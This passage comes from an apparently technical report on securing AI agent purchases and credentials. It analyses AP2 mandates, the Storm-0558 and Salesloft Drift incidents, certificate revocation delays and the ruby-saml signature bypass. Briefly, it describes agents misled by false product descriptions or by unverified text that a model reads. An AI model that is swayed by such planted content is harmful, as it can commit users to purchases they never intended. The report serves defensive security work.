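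If a verifier runs on several servers, they need to share the list of used nonces, or a copied mandate could succeed on a server that had not seen the original. With a shared list, nonces stop replay almost completely. They don't prevent manipulated choices, because an order that results from a false product claim is new and has a new nonce. The developers of the runtime program treat such manipulation as an open problem outside its scope.

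### Authorisation, disputes and missing figures

AP2's defenders can reply to these studies that it was never meant to guarantee a sensible purchase, and that a signed card receipt doesn't either. PayPal, which plans to support AP2, emphasises that every payment can be traced to a real user, merchant or card issuer, and that signed records will help to settle disputes. The mandates do well by this standard, since the parties can agree on what the user approved and what the merchant charged.

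The reply describes the mandates fairly but doesn't account for everything AP2's publishers promise. On AP2's website, they give as one reason for the protocol that a merchant needs to know whether an agent's request reflects "the user's true intent", without errors or hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). They present signed proof of intent as a direct answer to that risk. The tests by Louck and colleagues contradict this wherever the limits leave the agent a real choice.

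If a merchant misleads a user's agent, the evidence may not help the user even in a dispute. The sample checkout records the product's name, its price, and the shipping and return policies, but not the description that the agent read. A false claim in that description would be missing from the signed record, and the merchant could produce a valid mandate for exactly what it sold. A signed product description would keep the false claim on record, as with signed agent cards. AP2 leaves open how payment companies should decide disputes.

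No figures from real purchases appear to be available, so nobody can yet compare fraud or mistaken orders under AP2 with those in ordinary online shopping. In July 2026, Lumar described AP2 as being in early pilots, with no verified production deployment by an outside company and no independent measurements. Aviv and colleagues likewise did not find a complete public system. A useful comparison would count purchases that users disputed or returned as the wrong product, because AP2 already catches payments that exceed the limit or have invalid signatures.

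## Stolen signing keys and access tokens

AP2's mandates, like every other signed record described so far, protect people only while no one but the rightful owner can use the key. When Safin and colleagues simulated an attacker who held the real signing secret, the signature check did not stop any attacks. In real attacks, one group used a stolen Microsoft key in 2023 to read the email of senior US officials, and another used login tokens stolen from Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, in August 2025 to copy customer records from many businesses.

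### Making new assertions and reusing old ones

Someone who steals the printer maker's signing key can write an authorisation for any shop, any country and any dates. They can do this on their own computer, without contacting the maker again, and every office that accepts the maker's key will accept the authorisation.

A stolen bearer token lets a thief do less than a stolen signing key. Suppose the office's agent has an account at the toner shop and sends a token with each order. Anyone who copies the token can order on the office's account, but can't use it at another shop, pose as another customer or extend its expiry date. To reach 700 accounts, a thief needs at least 700 tokens.

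A shop can cancel a stolen token and inconvenience one customer, but if offices stop accepting the maker's stolen key, they also reject every genuine authorisation signed with it.

A bearer token can itself be a signed assertion. Microsoft's email tokens are signed assertions, so the thieves in 2023 used a stolen signing key to forge them.

### Forged logins to Microsoft email

When someone signs in to Microsoft's hosted email, an identity system issues a short signed token that names the account, and the mail server opens the mailbox if the signature is correct. The security company Sophos explains that any server can check such a token without a shared list of issued tokens.

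The fullest account of the intrusion is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government officials and industry experts. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that several sources link to the Chinese state, had a private key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. In May and June 2023, the group used tokens forged with this key to enter mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The organisations included the US State and Commerce Departments, four foreign government bodies and three think tanks. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

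The stolen key could have opened almost any mailbox on the service. Microsoft believes the group kept its list of targets short to avoid detection, so the number of victims is a poor measure of how much access the key gave.

Nobody had broken the cryptography. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later recreated the group's method of extracting email, but it could not reproduce the forged token because it didn't have the key.

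### A consumer key on enterprise mail

Microsoft ran separate consumer and enterprise identity systems, each with its own keys, so a consumer key should not have given access to a government mailbox. In September 2018 it began publishing both systems' public keys at one address, for customers whose programs had to work with both. An enterprise mail server should accept a token only if its signature verifies under an enterprise key, but Microsoft's mail system accepted signatures that verified under a key from either system.

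Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) attributes this to a misunderstanding between teams. Microsoft gave developers a library that checked signatures but not which system a key belonged to. The documentation explained that programs had to make the second check themselves. When the mail system switched to the common address in 2022, its developers assumed that the library made both checks and added none of their own, so the system accepted valid signatures made with another system's key.

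The 2016 key should also have been out of use by then. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but it replaced consumer keys by hand and stopped altogether that year after a major outage linked to the manual process. Staff received no automatic alerts about the age of active keys. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys. If the missing check had been in place, the Board adds, the intrusion would not have reached any enterprise customer. The personal accounts would still have been exposed, since the key was meant for them.

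### The log that revealed the intrusion

The State Department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June 2023. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written, which compared the applications reading each mailbox with those that normally did. The rule had raised false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft.

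The rule depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, which few, if any, of the other victims had bought. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft a week later that it had been breached too. It could not examine past activity because Microsoft had not collected the detailed logs for customers without that licence.

Microsoft first assumed that the group had compromised devices or stolen ordinary logins. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, acting on Microsoft's early advice, spent two days collecting victims' devices in case someone had taken tokens from them. On 26 June Microsoft found that the tokens carried signatures from the 2016 key and had not come from its identity system. (The Board dates Microsoft's invalidation of the key to 24 June, two days before this discovery, and does not explain the order.)

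Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with the stolen key, so every token that carried its signature was a forgery. Microsoft could therefore identify the victims by searching its logs for those tokens.

### What Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the signing key was stolen, including an insider and a quantum computer able to break the cryptography. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory saved when the program fails. According to this explanation, staff had moved the crash dump to a less protected network, where Storm-0558 reached it through an engineer's account.

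Microsoft had not found any snapshot containing the key. It told the Board so in November 2023 but did not correct the public statement until March 2024. Microsoft still thinks it most likely that operational errors let the key out of the signing environment and that Storm-0558 then used an engineer's account to get it. The group did break into Microsoft's corporate network through that account in 2021, by capturing and replaying the engineer's token. But Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting the two intrusions, and its logs from the period no longer exist.

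When the Board finished its review, Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key, and no one could rule out that the group had taken other keys. A company that doesn't know how a key leaked can't be sure that a replacement won't leak the same way.

### The tokens from the Drift chat agent

Salesloft, a maker of sales software, sells companies a website chatbot called Drift. Drift connects to other services, such as the companies' Salesforce customer databases, to record what visitors say and look up existing customers. Drift held a token for each connection.

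Google staff described the thefts in a notice dated 26 August 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Salesloft's *Trust Center* carries the findings of Mandiant, the Google-owned security company Salesloft hired to investigate. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* give the dates when Salesforce cut the connections.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
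|---|---|
| March to June | An intruder uses Salesloft's account at GitHub, a service for storing code, and downloads code |
| Later, date not given | The intruder enters Drift's cloud environment and takes customers' tokens |
| 8 to 18 August, at least | The intruder exports data from Salesforce databases |
| 9 August | The intruder reads email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
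| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's tokens |
| 27 August | Salesforce announces that it has disabled the Drift connection |
| 28 August | Google warns that the theft covers Drift's other connections; Salesforce disables all its connections with Salesloft's software |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |

Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens at least 12 days after the first export and two days after the last one Google had dated. That day, Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but, as Krebs on Security (2025) noted, did not tell them about the theft. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with an API key, another kind of bearer credential, had to cancel each key themselves.

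The number of victims is uncertain. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Some of these may have lost no data. *Salesforce-Connected Third-Party Drift Application Incident Response* (2025), a statement by Palo Alto Networks, one of the victims, puts the total in the hundreds and says the company lost mostly business contacts and basic records of customer cases.

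Salesforce and Google said that the theft did not involve a fault in Salesforce's platform. The tokens were genuine, and Salesforce's servers accepted them as designed. The published findings also do not describe any manipulation of the chatbot's language model. Thakker recommends using a proxy to keep credentials away from the model, but this would not have stopped an intruder who reached the place where Drift stored the credentials.

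Mandiant found that the intruder had used GitHub access tokens to search for secrets in Salesloft's code. The intruder then used Drift's tokens to get into the customers' databases and, according to Larsen and colleagues, searched the exported data for passwords and for keys to the customers' cloud accounts. In early September, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder first got into its GitHub account. Mandiant's final summary does not explain it either.

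### One forgery, accepted everywhere

A verifier checks a message's contents, which are the same whether the signer owns the key or stole it. A complete check would have rejected the tokens Storm-0558 forged for enterprise mail, because they were signed with a consumer key. Tokens forged for personal accounts would have passed even a complete check of the signature and issuer.

When a signing key is stolen, the share of forgeries that the verifier misses, m, rises from almost 0 to 1 for messages signed with that key, at every relying party on the same day. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, errors rise from about 50 back to 70. An agent without a verifier that fell for only half of the 20 forgeries would make 60 errors, so an agent that stops reading carefully because it relies on the verifier is worse off than if it had none.

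Signing can still reduce errors on average. Suppose a forger sends one false message to 1,000 agents. If the message is unsigned and each agent has a 5 per cent chance of believing it, about 50 agents act on it. If all the agents insist on a signature, and the forger has the right key in one campaign out of 100, an average of 10 agents per campaign act on it. But those errors all happen in the one campaign where the forger has the key, and 1,000 wrong payments at once could ruin an organisation that would survive 50.

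The forger with a key also avoids raising an alarm. In the unsigned case, about 950 agents refuse the message, and any of them could warn the others. Even careless readers would provide some protection. If each of the 22 organisations had a 10 per cent chance of doubting a forged login, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one of them did would be

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90 per cent.

Servers that check a signature with the same code and the same key all get the same result, so the check never produces that first doubt. Agents that run on the same language model would not be fully independent either, so they would gain less than this figure suggests.

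Human readers do doubt messages, but sometimes they doubt genuine ones. Some victims of Storm-0558 mistook Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, and he changed the password without using the link.

Both thefts left evidence in how the thieves used their access. The State Department's rule checked for unfamiliar applications, and Salesloft told its partners to compare connections with the known internet addresses of Drift's servers and treat successful logins from any other address as suspect. This comparison can reveal a thief even when the stolen token is valid. A service can also make the comparison before granting access and refuse a Drift token that arrives from an unknown address.

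### Protecting keys and limiting tokens

Five kinds of protection would have had very different effects on the two thefts.

| Protection | Microsoft's signing key | Drift's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware key storage | Could have prevented the theft, depending on how it happened | Little help for ordinary bearer tokens |
| Narrow scope | Would have limited the victims | Would have limited the data taken |
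| Rotation | Would have made the old key useless | Helps only if it covers the tokens used for renewal |
| Tokens bound to a holder's key | Little help against forged tokens | Would have helped if the thief could not also take that key |
| Record of issued credentials | Would have exposed the forgeries | No help, because the tokens were genuine |

A hardware security module is a device that creates a private key and keeps it inside. Programs send the device data to sign and receive only signatures. A snapshot of such a program's memory can't contain the key, so a module would have prevented the leak that Microsoft first described. An intruder who controls a connected program can still request signatures, but only while the intrusion lasts. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends this kind of isolated storage but accepts that traditional modules may not suit every very large system. An ordinary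 bearer token can't stay inside a device, because a program has to send the whole token with each request.

Limiting what each key can sign for reduces the damage from a theft only if the verifier enforces the limit. Microsoft's 2016 key signed tokens for all consumers, and for enterprises too because the mail system ignored the key's narrower scope. The Board suggests a separate key for each customer, so that a thief would need to steal 22 keys to enter 22 organisations. Requiring several signers, as some approval schemes do, would also raise the number of keys a thief needs.

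The problem with Drift was that the services had granted it the permissions the intruder used. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) argues that Drift had far more access to Salesforce than a chatbot needs. One of the intruder's published queries was for up to 10,000 support cases. A token that only let Drift add new contacts and look up one customer at a time would have made bulk export slow or impossible.

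**Rotation.** If an issuer replaces its key every T days and a thief steals it at a random moment, the key remains useful for T/2 days on average. With monthly replacement, the Board's example, that would be about 15 days. Storm-0558's key was seven years old and had no working expiry date. Microsoft's outage shows why operators put off rotation, and the Board wants it automated and monitored. However, a thief with lasting access to the signing system could steal each new key, and nobody knows whether Storm-0558 had such access.

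OAuth access tokens often expire within hours, but a program such as Drift also holds a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. The thief took both kinds, so short-lived access tokens alone would not have kept the thief out. Some services issue a new refresh token at each use and cancel the old one. If the thief and the owner then both try to use the same refresh token, the service can detect the reuse.

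The Board recommends binding each token to its holder's key with a standard called Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession. The program that will use the token creates a key pair, and the issuer writes a digest of the public key into the token. For each request, the program uses the private key to create a new signature over details such as the web address and the time. The server checks that the signature matches the key identified in the token, so someone who has copied only the token can't use it.

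This is the most direct remedy for what happened to Drift's customers, but its effectiveness would have depended on where Drift stored its private key. Mandiant found that the intruder had copied secrets from the settings that Drift's programs read when they start. The intruder would probably have copied a private key stored there too. If the key had been in a hardware module, the intruder would have had to send requests through Drift's own systems.

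Binding tokens would not have stopped Storm-0558's forgeries, because someone who holds the issuer's key can create a token bound to their own key pair and prove they hold that pair. Bound tokens would mainly have helped the investigators, who could have ruled out stolen tokens sooner and left the victims' phones alone. Binding might also have blocked the 2021 break-in, when the group replayed an engineer's token.

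**Records of issued credentials.** Google gives most of its credentials a unique identifier and records each one in a database when issuing it. A server that receives a token looks it up in the database, and a forged token won't be there even if its signature is valid. With this check, Microsoft's mail servers would have rejected Storm-0558's tokens on first use. The lookup is less convenient than the method Sophos describes, because the server must again consult a list. The Board notes that it can't cover outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins. Some providers instead add undisclosed details to their tokens, which may make forged tokens detectable until forgers learn to copy those details.

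A public log does a similar job for credentials that last longer. Companies that issue website certificates enter them in public logs that anyone can read and nobody can alter unnoticed, and the major browsers reject a certificate without proof that a log has received it. To get a forged certificate past these browsers, someone with a stolen issuing key has to publish it where the website's owner can find it. Such a log would be a poor fit for email tokens, because there are too many of them and the entries could reveal who signed in and when. It would work better for the printer maker's authorisations, which are few and hardly secret. If offices accepted only logged authorisations, the maker could compare the log with its sales records each morning and find any shop it had never approved.

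## The delay between revoking a credential and its refusal

A printer maker that finds an unapproved shop in its log can revoke the shop's authorisation at once. But an office's agent will keep accepting the authorisation until it receives notice of the revocation, because the signature still verifies. Web browsers have faced the same delay for decades. Every secure website has a certificate, a signed file that links its domain name to a public key, and the certificate authority that issued it may have to revoke it before it expires. The industry has tried several ways to notify browsers of revocations, and it now relies increasingly on certificates with short lifetimes.

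### Revocation lists and status queries

A certificate revocation list is a signed file of the serial numbers of certificates that an authority has withdrawn. A browser downloads the list and looks for the certificate it has just received. Authorities typically publish a new list daily or monthly, according to *Shaping a Quantum-Resistant Future* (2026), so a browser's copy may be out of date.

With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser checks a single certificate with the authority while connecting to the website. The authority returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The rules of the CA/Browser Forum (2026), a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, require each answer to be valid for between eight hours and ten days. A "good" answer signed a minute before a revocation can therefore remain valid for days after it.

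The same rules require an authority to revoke a certificate within 24 hours of obtaining evidence that someone has stolen the private key, and within five days of obtaining evidence of other misuse. The authority then has another 24 hours to publish a new list of revoked certificates. Browsers should check a certificate's status, but the rules don't require them to.

### Why browsers ignored failed queries

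When a status query failed, most browsers connected anyway, as if the answer had been "good". Engineers call this failing open, and they call refusing the connection failing closed. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a blog post by a developer of Google's Chrome browser, explains the choice. A hotel's wireless network may ask guests to sign in on a secure page while blocking every other address, including the authority's status server, so a browser that insisted on an answer could never show the sign-in page. Failing closed would also make many websites unreachable whenever one authority's server was down.

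But someone who can intercept a connection to a website can usually block the status query too. The check then fails, and the browser accepts the revoked certificate. The query therefore gave little protection against the attackers it was meant to stop. It also took a median of about 300 milliseconds in 2012 and revealed to the authority who was visiting which website. Chrome's developers planned to stop making these queries, and most browsers that still use OCSP, the protocol for them, accept a certificate when the check fails, according to *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025).

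The CA/Browser Forum made OCSP optional in 2023 and required revocation lists instead. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. At its peak that year, the service had handled about 340 billion queries a month. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason for the shutdown and the cost of running the service as another. The shutdown was easier because most OCSP implementations fail open and would keep working without answers, as Let's Encrypt's parent organisation, ISRG, had reassured operators of other software.

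### Lists delivered in advance

A browser can avoid the query by receiving a list of revoked certificates in advance, a method Chrome adopted. An attacker can still block updates to the list, but must do so continuously from the moment of revocation, whereas a query only has to be blocked during the attack.

Chrome's developers wanted to keep the list small by leaving out most revocations, which they considered purely administrative. By 2025 the list contained about 35,000 of four million revocations, or roughly 1 per cent, according to Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, disputes that anyone can pick out the dangerous ones. About half of all revocations have no stated reason, and certificate authorities often use the reason codes ambiguously.

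CRLite is Mozilla's method of compressing all revocations of publicly logged certificates into a form that a browser can store. The original lists number about 3,000 and total 300 megabytes, while Firefox downloads an average of 300 kilobytes of CRLite data a day. Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users starting with Firefox 137. As the share of checks made with CRLite rose from zero to 80 per cent, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds.

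Coverage is thus nearly complete in Firefox, but the delay remains. Firefox updates its copy every 12 hours. If the authority uses all the time it has, Firefox could still accept a certificate with a stolen key for 24 + 24 + 12 = 60 hours after the authority receives the evidence, plus the time Mozilla needs to prepare the update. Mozilla has published no measurement of the total delay.

### Certificates that expire sooner

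In April 2025 the forum voted to shorten certificates in three steps. No authority or browser maker voted against, though five authorities abstained. Helme, in *Shorter certificates are coming*, sets out the schedule:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum validity |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

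According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), revocation is unreliable because several parties have to act before it takes effect. But the expiry date is in the certificate, so a browser needs only a clock to check it. Shorter certificate lifetimes also reduce unreported errors, such as a certificate that still names a domain's previous owner.

Revocation would still be necessary under the new 47-day maximum, because a stolen certificate would have about 23 days left on average. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) removed the requirement to revoke only for certificates valid for up to ten days, and lowered that limit to seven days from March 2026. A status answer could also remain valid for up to ten days, so a thief gained no more time from an unrevoked short-lived certificate than from a revoked longer-lived one with an old "good" answer.

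### How many transactions get through

The time during which a thief can use a stolen credential is

time to notice + time to publish + min(cache life, remaining life of the credential).

The cache life is how long a verifier relies on a status it has already fetched. The credential's remaining life is counted from when the revocation is published. The last term is the shorter of the two because a thief can use the credential only until the verifier fetches the revoked status or the credential expires, whichever comes first.

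Suppose a thief uses a stolen credential for 10 transactions a minute, and the owner notices after one hour. The table gives the most transactions the thief could make in each of four invented cases. In the first three, the issuer acts the moment the owner notices.

| Arrangement | Longest exposure | Transactions |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute tokens that the issuer stops renewing | 1 hour 5 minutes | 650 |
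| Long-lived credential, status cached for 12 hours | 13 hours | 7,800 |
| 24-hour credential, no status check | 24 hours | 14,400 |
| Long-lived credential, 48 hours to revoke and publish, status cached for 12 hours | 61 hours | 36,600 |

The first row applies to a thief who can renew tokens until the issuer stops renewing them. A thief who copied only one token could make at most 50 transactions with it.

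Of the 650 transactions, 600 happen before anyone notices the theft. Cutting the token's life from five minutes to one would prevent 40 transactions, while noticing the theft after 30 minutes would prevent 300. In the Drift case, the tokens were revoked at least 12 days after the first export, so shortening the last step by minutes would have made no difference.

An issuer can also limit the number of uses. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) compares revocation methods in a simulation that includes an agent carrying out 100 operations per tick, the unit of time. If the agent's credential lasts 60 ticks, it can carry out up to 6,000 operations after a revocation. If it has to obtain fresh permission after every 50 operations, it can complete at most 50 more. This limit holds however fast the agent works, which is useful because a hijacked agent may work much faster than its owner expected.

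### Status lists, short tokens and pushed events

Issuers can revoke verifiable credentials using the Bitstring Status List, a web standard from the W3C. The issuer gives each credential a position in a long row of bits and publishes the row as a signed, compressed file. If the toner shop's authorisation has position 4,217, the printer maker revokes it by changing that bit from 0 to 1 and signing the file again. A list for 131,072 credentials takes up 16 kilobytes before compression. The office's verifier downloads the whole list instead of querying the status of one shop, so the maker doesn't learn which shop the office is about to use. The delay before the verifier refuses a revoked credential depends on how long it keeps its copy of the list.

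Short-lived tokens need no revocation list, because the issuer can refuse to renew them and let them expire. Otsuka and colleagues rate short-lived credentials issued to running programs as the most mature way for agents to authenticate, with systems already in large-scale use. But every agent then depends on the issuer. If tokens last five minutes and the issuer is down for ten, all its agents stop.

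An issuer can also notify verifiers directly. The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines signed messages that an issuer sends to subscribed services when, for example, it ends a session. A service can refuse the credential within moments of receiving the message. If the message doesn't arrive, the service has no sign that anything is wrong, so these messages work best with short expiry times.

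A credential can keep working after the revocation message has been received. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) describes a workflow in which eight gateways, programs that pass an agent's calls on to tools, each hold a cached copy of the agent's authority. If one gateway keeps its old copy, the agent can still act through it, even though the issuer has recorded a successful revocation. The paper therefore treats revocation as complete only when there is evidence that every gateway on a declared list enforced it during a set period. Refused calls alone are not enough evidence, because a gateway that had stopped working would also refuse every call. The method cannot cover gateways missing from the list.

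*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) reports one of the few measured delays. The broker is a program that checks an agent's authority before running its commands on cloud systems. It checked a revocation service every five seconds and kept each answer for five seconds. After a revocation, it took 2.6 seconds on average, and at most 5.2, to start refusing all requests. At 10 transactions a minute, the thief in the earlier example would complete at most about one more. But the test covered a single broker with its own revocation service. Checking every five seconds also means 17,280 queries a day from each verifier, which would be a heavy load for an issuer with thousands of verifiers.

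### When the status is unavailable

An agent that can't fetch a credential's status has several options, each with a different cost:

| Response | If the credential is still good | If the issuer has revoked it |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | No cost | The thief succeeds |
| Refuse | The work is lost | The thief is stopped |
| Use the last known status up to a maximum age | No cost in short outages | The thief succeeds until that age |
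| Hold the action until a deadline, then refuse | The work is late or lost | The thief is stopped |
| Ask a person | It takes up someone's time | The result depends on what the person can find out |

An agent that proceeds when it cannot reach the status service has the same weakness that browsers had. An attacker who blocks the service can keep the agent relying on its cached status, and so accepting a revoked credential, until the block ends or the credential expires. This may be acceptable for a five-minute token, but not for an authorisation that is valid until December.

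Refusing credentials that can't be checked also blocks legitimate transactions. During a two-hour outage, an agent that normally makes 10 purchases a minute would miss 1,200, and every other agent relying on the same service would also stop. An operator could compare this loss with the harm from accepting revoked credentials, which are likely to be more common than usual during an outage because attackers can cause the outage themselves.

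Agents have less reason than browsers to fail open, because an order for toner can usually wait ten minutes, while a web page has a person waiting for it. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) provides test cases based on this difference. If the system knows that a delegation has been revoked, it must refuse before reserving anything. If it lacks required evidence that may still arrive, it holds the action and records what would let it resume, when to give up and what to do then. If someone else could approve the action, the system asks them and repeats the check once they approve.

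For frequent, low-value actions, relying on a credential's last known status is often a sensible compromise. The Sovereign Execution Broker did this, and when researchers cut it off from its revocation service in 1,000 test cases, it refused every request once its cached answer had expired. Asking a person for approval suits rare, high-value actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that people who have to reauthorise too often grant broad "remember my approval" permissions that outlast the token that prompted the request.

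### Withdrawing one link in a delegation chain

The toner chain runs from the office through a purchasing agent and an ordering agent to a delivery agent. If the office discovers that the ordering agent has been hijacked and revokes its authority, the delivery agent must stop too, since the ordering agent authorized it. Otherwise the hijacker could create helpers in advance and continue through them. The verifier in *AgentCap* checks every link for revocation, so it would detect that the ordering agent's authority had been revoked.

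A revocation message passed down a chain one agent at a time is delayed at each step. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* simulated a bank's ten agents in a three-level chain, where a message took ten ticks to arrive and each agent had a 50 per cent chance of acting in any tick. An agent would average about five operations during one ten-tick delay. In the simulation, operations got through while the revocation spread, and the number varied with the random timing of the agents' actions.

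Another method makes each agent's credential depend on regular heartbeat messages from the agent above it. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing design, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, which limits how long descendants can keep operating after a revocation, provided that clocks and keys behave as assumed. The limit depends on who checks the heartbeats. Suppose each heartbeat is valid for two minutes. If a verifier requires a recent one from every agent in the chain, the last agent stops within two minutes. If each agent checks only the one above it, the delays can add up to six minutes over three levels.

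Stopping everything below a withdrawn link can go too far when agents have more than one source of authority. The delivery agent might also work for the office's furniture buyer. *VERA* (2026) treats delegations as a network G in which each link e is one grant. If reach(G) is the set of agents connected to the user through valid links, the agents that should lose their authority are

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

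meaning those connected before the link was removed but not afterwards. The ordering agent is in this set, but the delivery agent is not, because it still has a path through the furniture buyer. It should keep only what that path allows, so it may deliver chairs but no longer toner. A simple cascade would have stopped it entirely. A cascade limited to one operator's agents has the opposite fault, because it misses descendants at other companies. *VERA* defines which agents should stop, and leaves open how to get the news to them when some participants are dishonest.

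### Orders already under way

A revocation can stop actions that have not happened yet. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that its effect therefore depends on how far an operation has progressed. For the toner order, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What the office can still do |
|---|---|
| The order is waiting to be sent | Block it |
| The shop has set the cartridges aside | Ask the shop to release them |
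| The shop has taken the payment | Ask for a refund |
| The cartridges have left | Return them |
| The agent has sent the shop confidential data | Nothing that takes the data back |

The first row requires a check just before the order goes out. If the agent checked its authority only when it queued the order, the order would still go out after the revocation.

Stopping every agent in the chain doesn't cancel the work they have already handed over. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a message, a reservation or a payment that is ready to complete may already be outside what the revocation covers. For instance, the shop's system may hold a valid order but have no record of the office's internal delegations. The office needs a record of these open commitments as well as a list of agents.

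Replacing the hijacked agent raises a similar problem. In a test case from *Testing Agentic Service Systems*, a new agent takes over while the old one's commitment is still in force. The system has to refuse the new agent's actions until that agent has its own grant, but the commitment must stay visible. In the toner example, the office may still owe the shop for forty cartridges, even though the agent that ordered them has lost its authority.

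### The NANDA index and one-second revocation

The NANDA index is a proposed worldwide directory of agents, published in July 2025. A client looks up an agent's name and receives a short signed record, which points to a longer signed file of the agent's abilities and addresses. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) lists "sub-second revocation and key rotation" among the design's five concrete guarantees, and attributes the speed to status lists and credentials that last less than five minutes.

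Neither short-lived credentials nor status lists ensure that a revoked credential is refused within a second. A five-minute credential with no status check can remain usable for almost five minutes after it is revoked. A status list could bring the delay under a second, but only if the issuer updated it immediately and every client fetched a new copy for each interaction. Raskar and colleagues tell clients to query revocation lists during interactions, but their advice that caches should expire sooner than the weakest credential would still permit a cache of several minutes.

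The design's sample records allow much longer delays. A client can cache one index record for an hour, and the design's most direct route takes the client from this record to the agent without opening the longer file. At 10 transactions a minute, a client on that route could send 600 transactions to a withdrawn agent before looking it up again. The sample file for a translation agent contains a certification valid for a year, with no link to a status list.

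Raskar and colleagues report no measurements of revocation and leave the formal definition of revocation protocols to future work, so "sub-second" is a design target. No one appears to have tested it since, or to have published a measurement of how long revocation takes in a delegation chain across several real companies.

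## Faults in the verifying code and hardware

A verifier with the right keys and a current revocation list can still accept a forgery if its own code is wrong. In March 2025 GitHub disclosed two such faults in ruby-saml, an open-source library that checks signed logins. They let someone with an ordinary account log in as anybody else in the organisation without stealing a key. Some processors can sign a statement about the software they are running. Such a statement might reassure an office that the other side runs a sound verifier, but researchers have forged these too.

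### One document and two parsers

SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language) is a standard for single sign-on, in which an employee logs in once with the company's identity provider and then opens other services without entering another password. The provider signs an assertion that names the employee and sends it to the service through the employee's browser. The employee could edit the assertion on the way, so the service relies on the signature to detect changes.

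The provider hashes the assertion, puts the digest into a short block and signs the block, so the signature covers the assertion only indirectly. The service then hashes the assertion, compares the result with the digest in the block, and checks the signature on the block. If both checks use the same block, they show that the provider signed this assertion.

GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* explains how ruby-saml could accept an assertion written by an attacker. The library read each document with two parsers, programs that turn text into a structure of named fields. The parsers normally agreed, but researchers constructed documents in which each found a different block. The library then checked the signature on the genuine block and compared the assertion with an unsigned digest in the other. Both checks succeeded, so the library accepted the assertion.

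The attacker needed one genuine signature made with the organisation's key. Any employee could get one by logging in, and some providers publish signed files that would also have worked. Replacing the key would not have helped, because the attacker could get a new signature at the next login. In the error account, m (the share of forgeries that the verifier misses) rises to 1 for anyone who knows the fault, as it does for someone who has stolen the signing key.

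GitHub found the faults while deciding whether to adopt ruby-saml again. It had stopped using the library in 2014 and written its own code, which also had flaws. An outside researcher and a member of GitHub's security team each noticed that the library used two parsers and built a working attack, and the second attack worked despite the fix planned for the first. Version 1.18.0, which fixed both, came out on 12 March 2025, 128 days after the first report. GitHub knew of no reliable trace of an attack and could only advise services to look for logins from unexpected places.

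### Acting on the data that the verifier returned

The first repair kept both parsers because removing one would have broken other software that used the library. GitHub considers the gap between the two comparisons the more basic fault. Even with two parsers, the library would have been safe from these attacks if it had taken the digest from the block whose signature it checked. GitHub's rule is that, after verification, a program should take information only from "the exact part that was actually verified".

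A verifier should return the data it verified as well as a yes or no. Suppose the toner office's verifier returns only "valid", and the ordering program then opens the shop's file again to find the country. When a field appears twice, some parsers keep the first value and others keep the last, so the verifier might check "Germany" while the ordering program reads "France". This can't happen if the ordering program uses only the fields that the verifier returns.

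A language model that reads the original file after the check is also a second parser, and a much less predictable one. It could take the country from a comment or a product description. The rule therefore applies to the agent's model too, so the model should receive the verified fields and not the file.

Microsoft's mail developers made a related mistake when they assumed that a library's approval covered a check it had never made.

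### Conditions in agent software

The ruby-saml faults occurred in one language, with a standard that companies had used for over a decade. A purchase by agents can involve several languages and formats. A2A has software kits for Python and JavaScript, its agent cards use one canonical form, and the credentials in the Berlin experiment used another. When one program checks a file and a different one uses it, the two may read its contents differently, as two verifiers might with the payment limit of 100.50 in AP2's documentation.

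The formats are also new. A2A's exact signing procedure and AP2's current mandates both date from 2026, so developers have had only months to write and test verifiers. Some wrote theirs for versions that no longer apply.

This argument relies on an analogy with ruby-saml, which can't show how often agent libraries contain such faults. Some newer formats also avoid canonicalization, one of SAML's difficulties.

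### How remote attestation works

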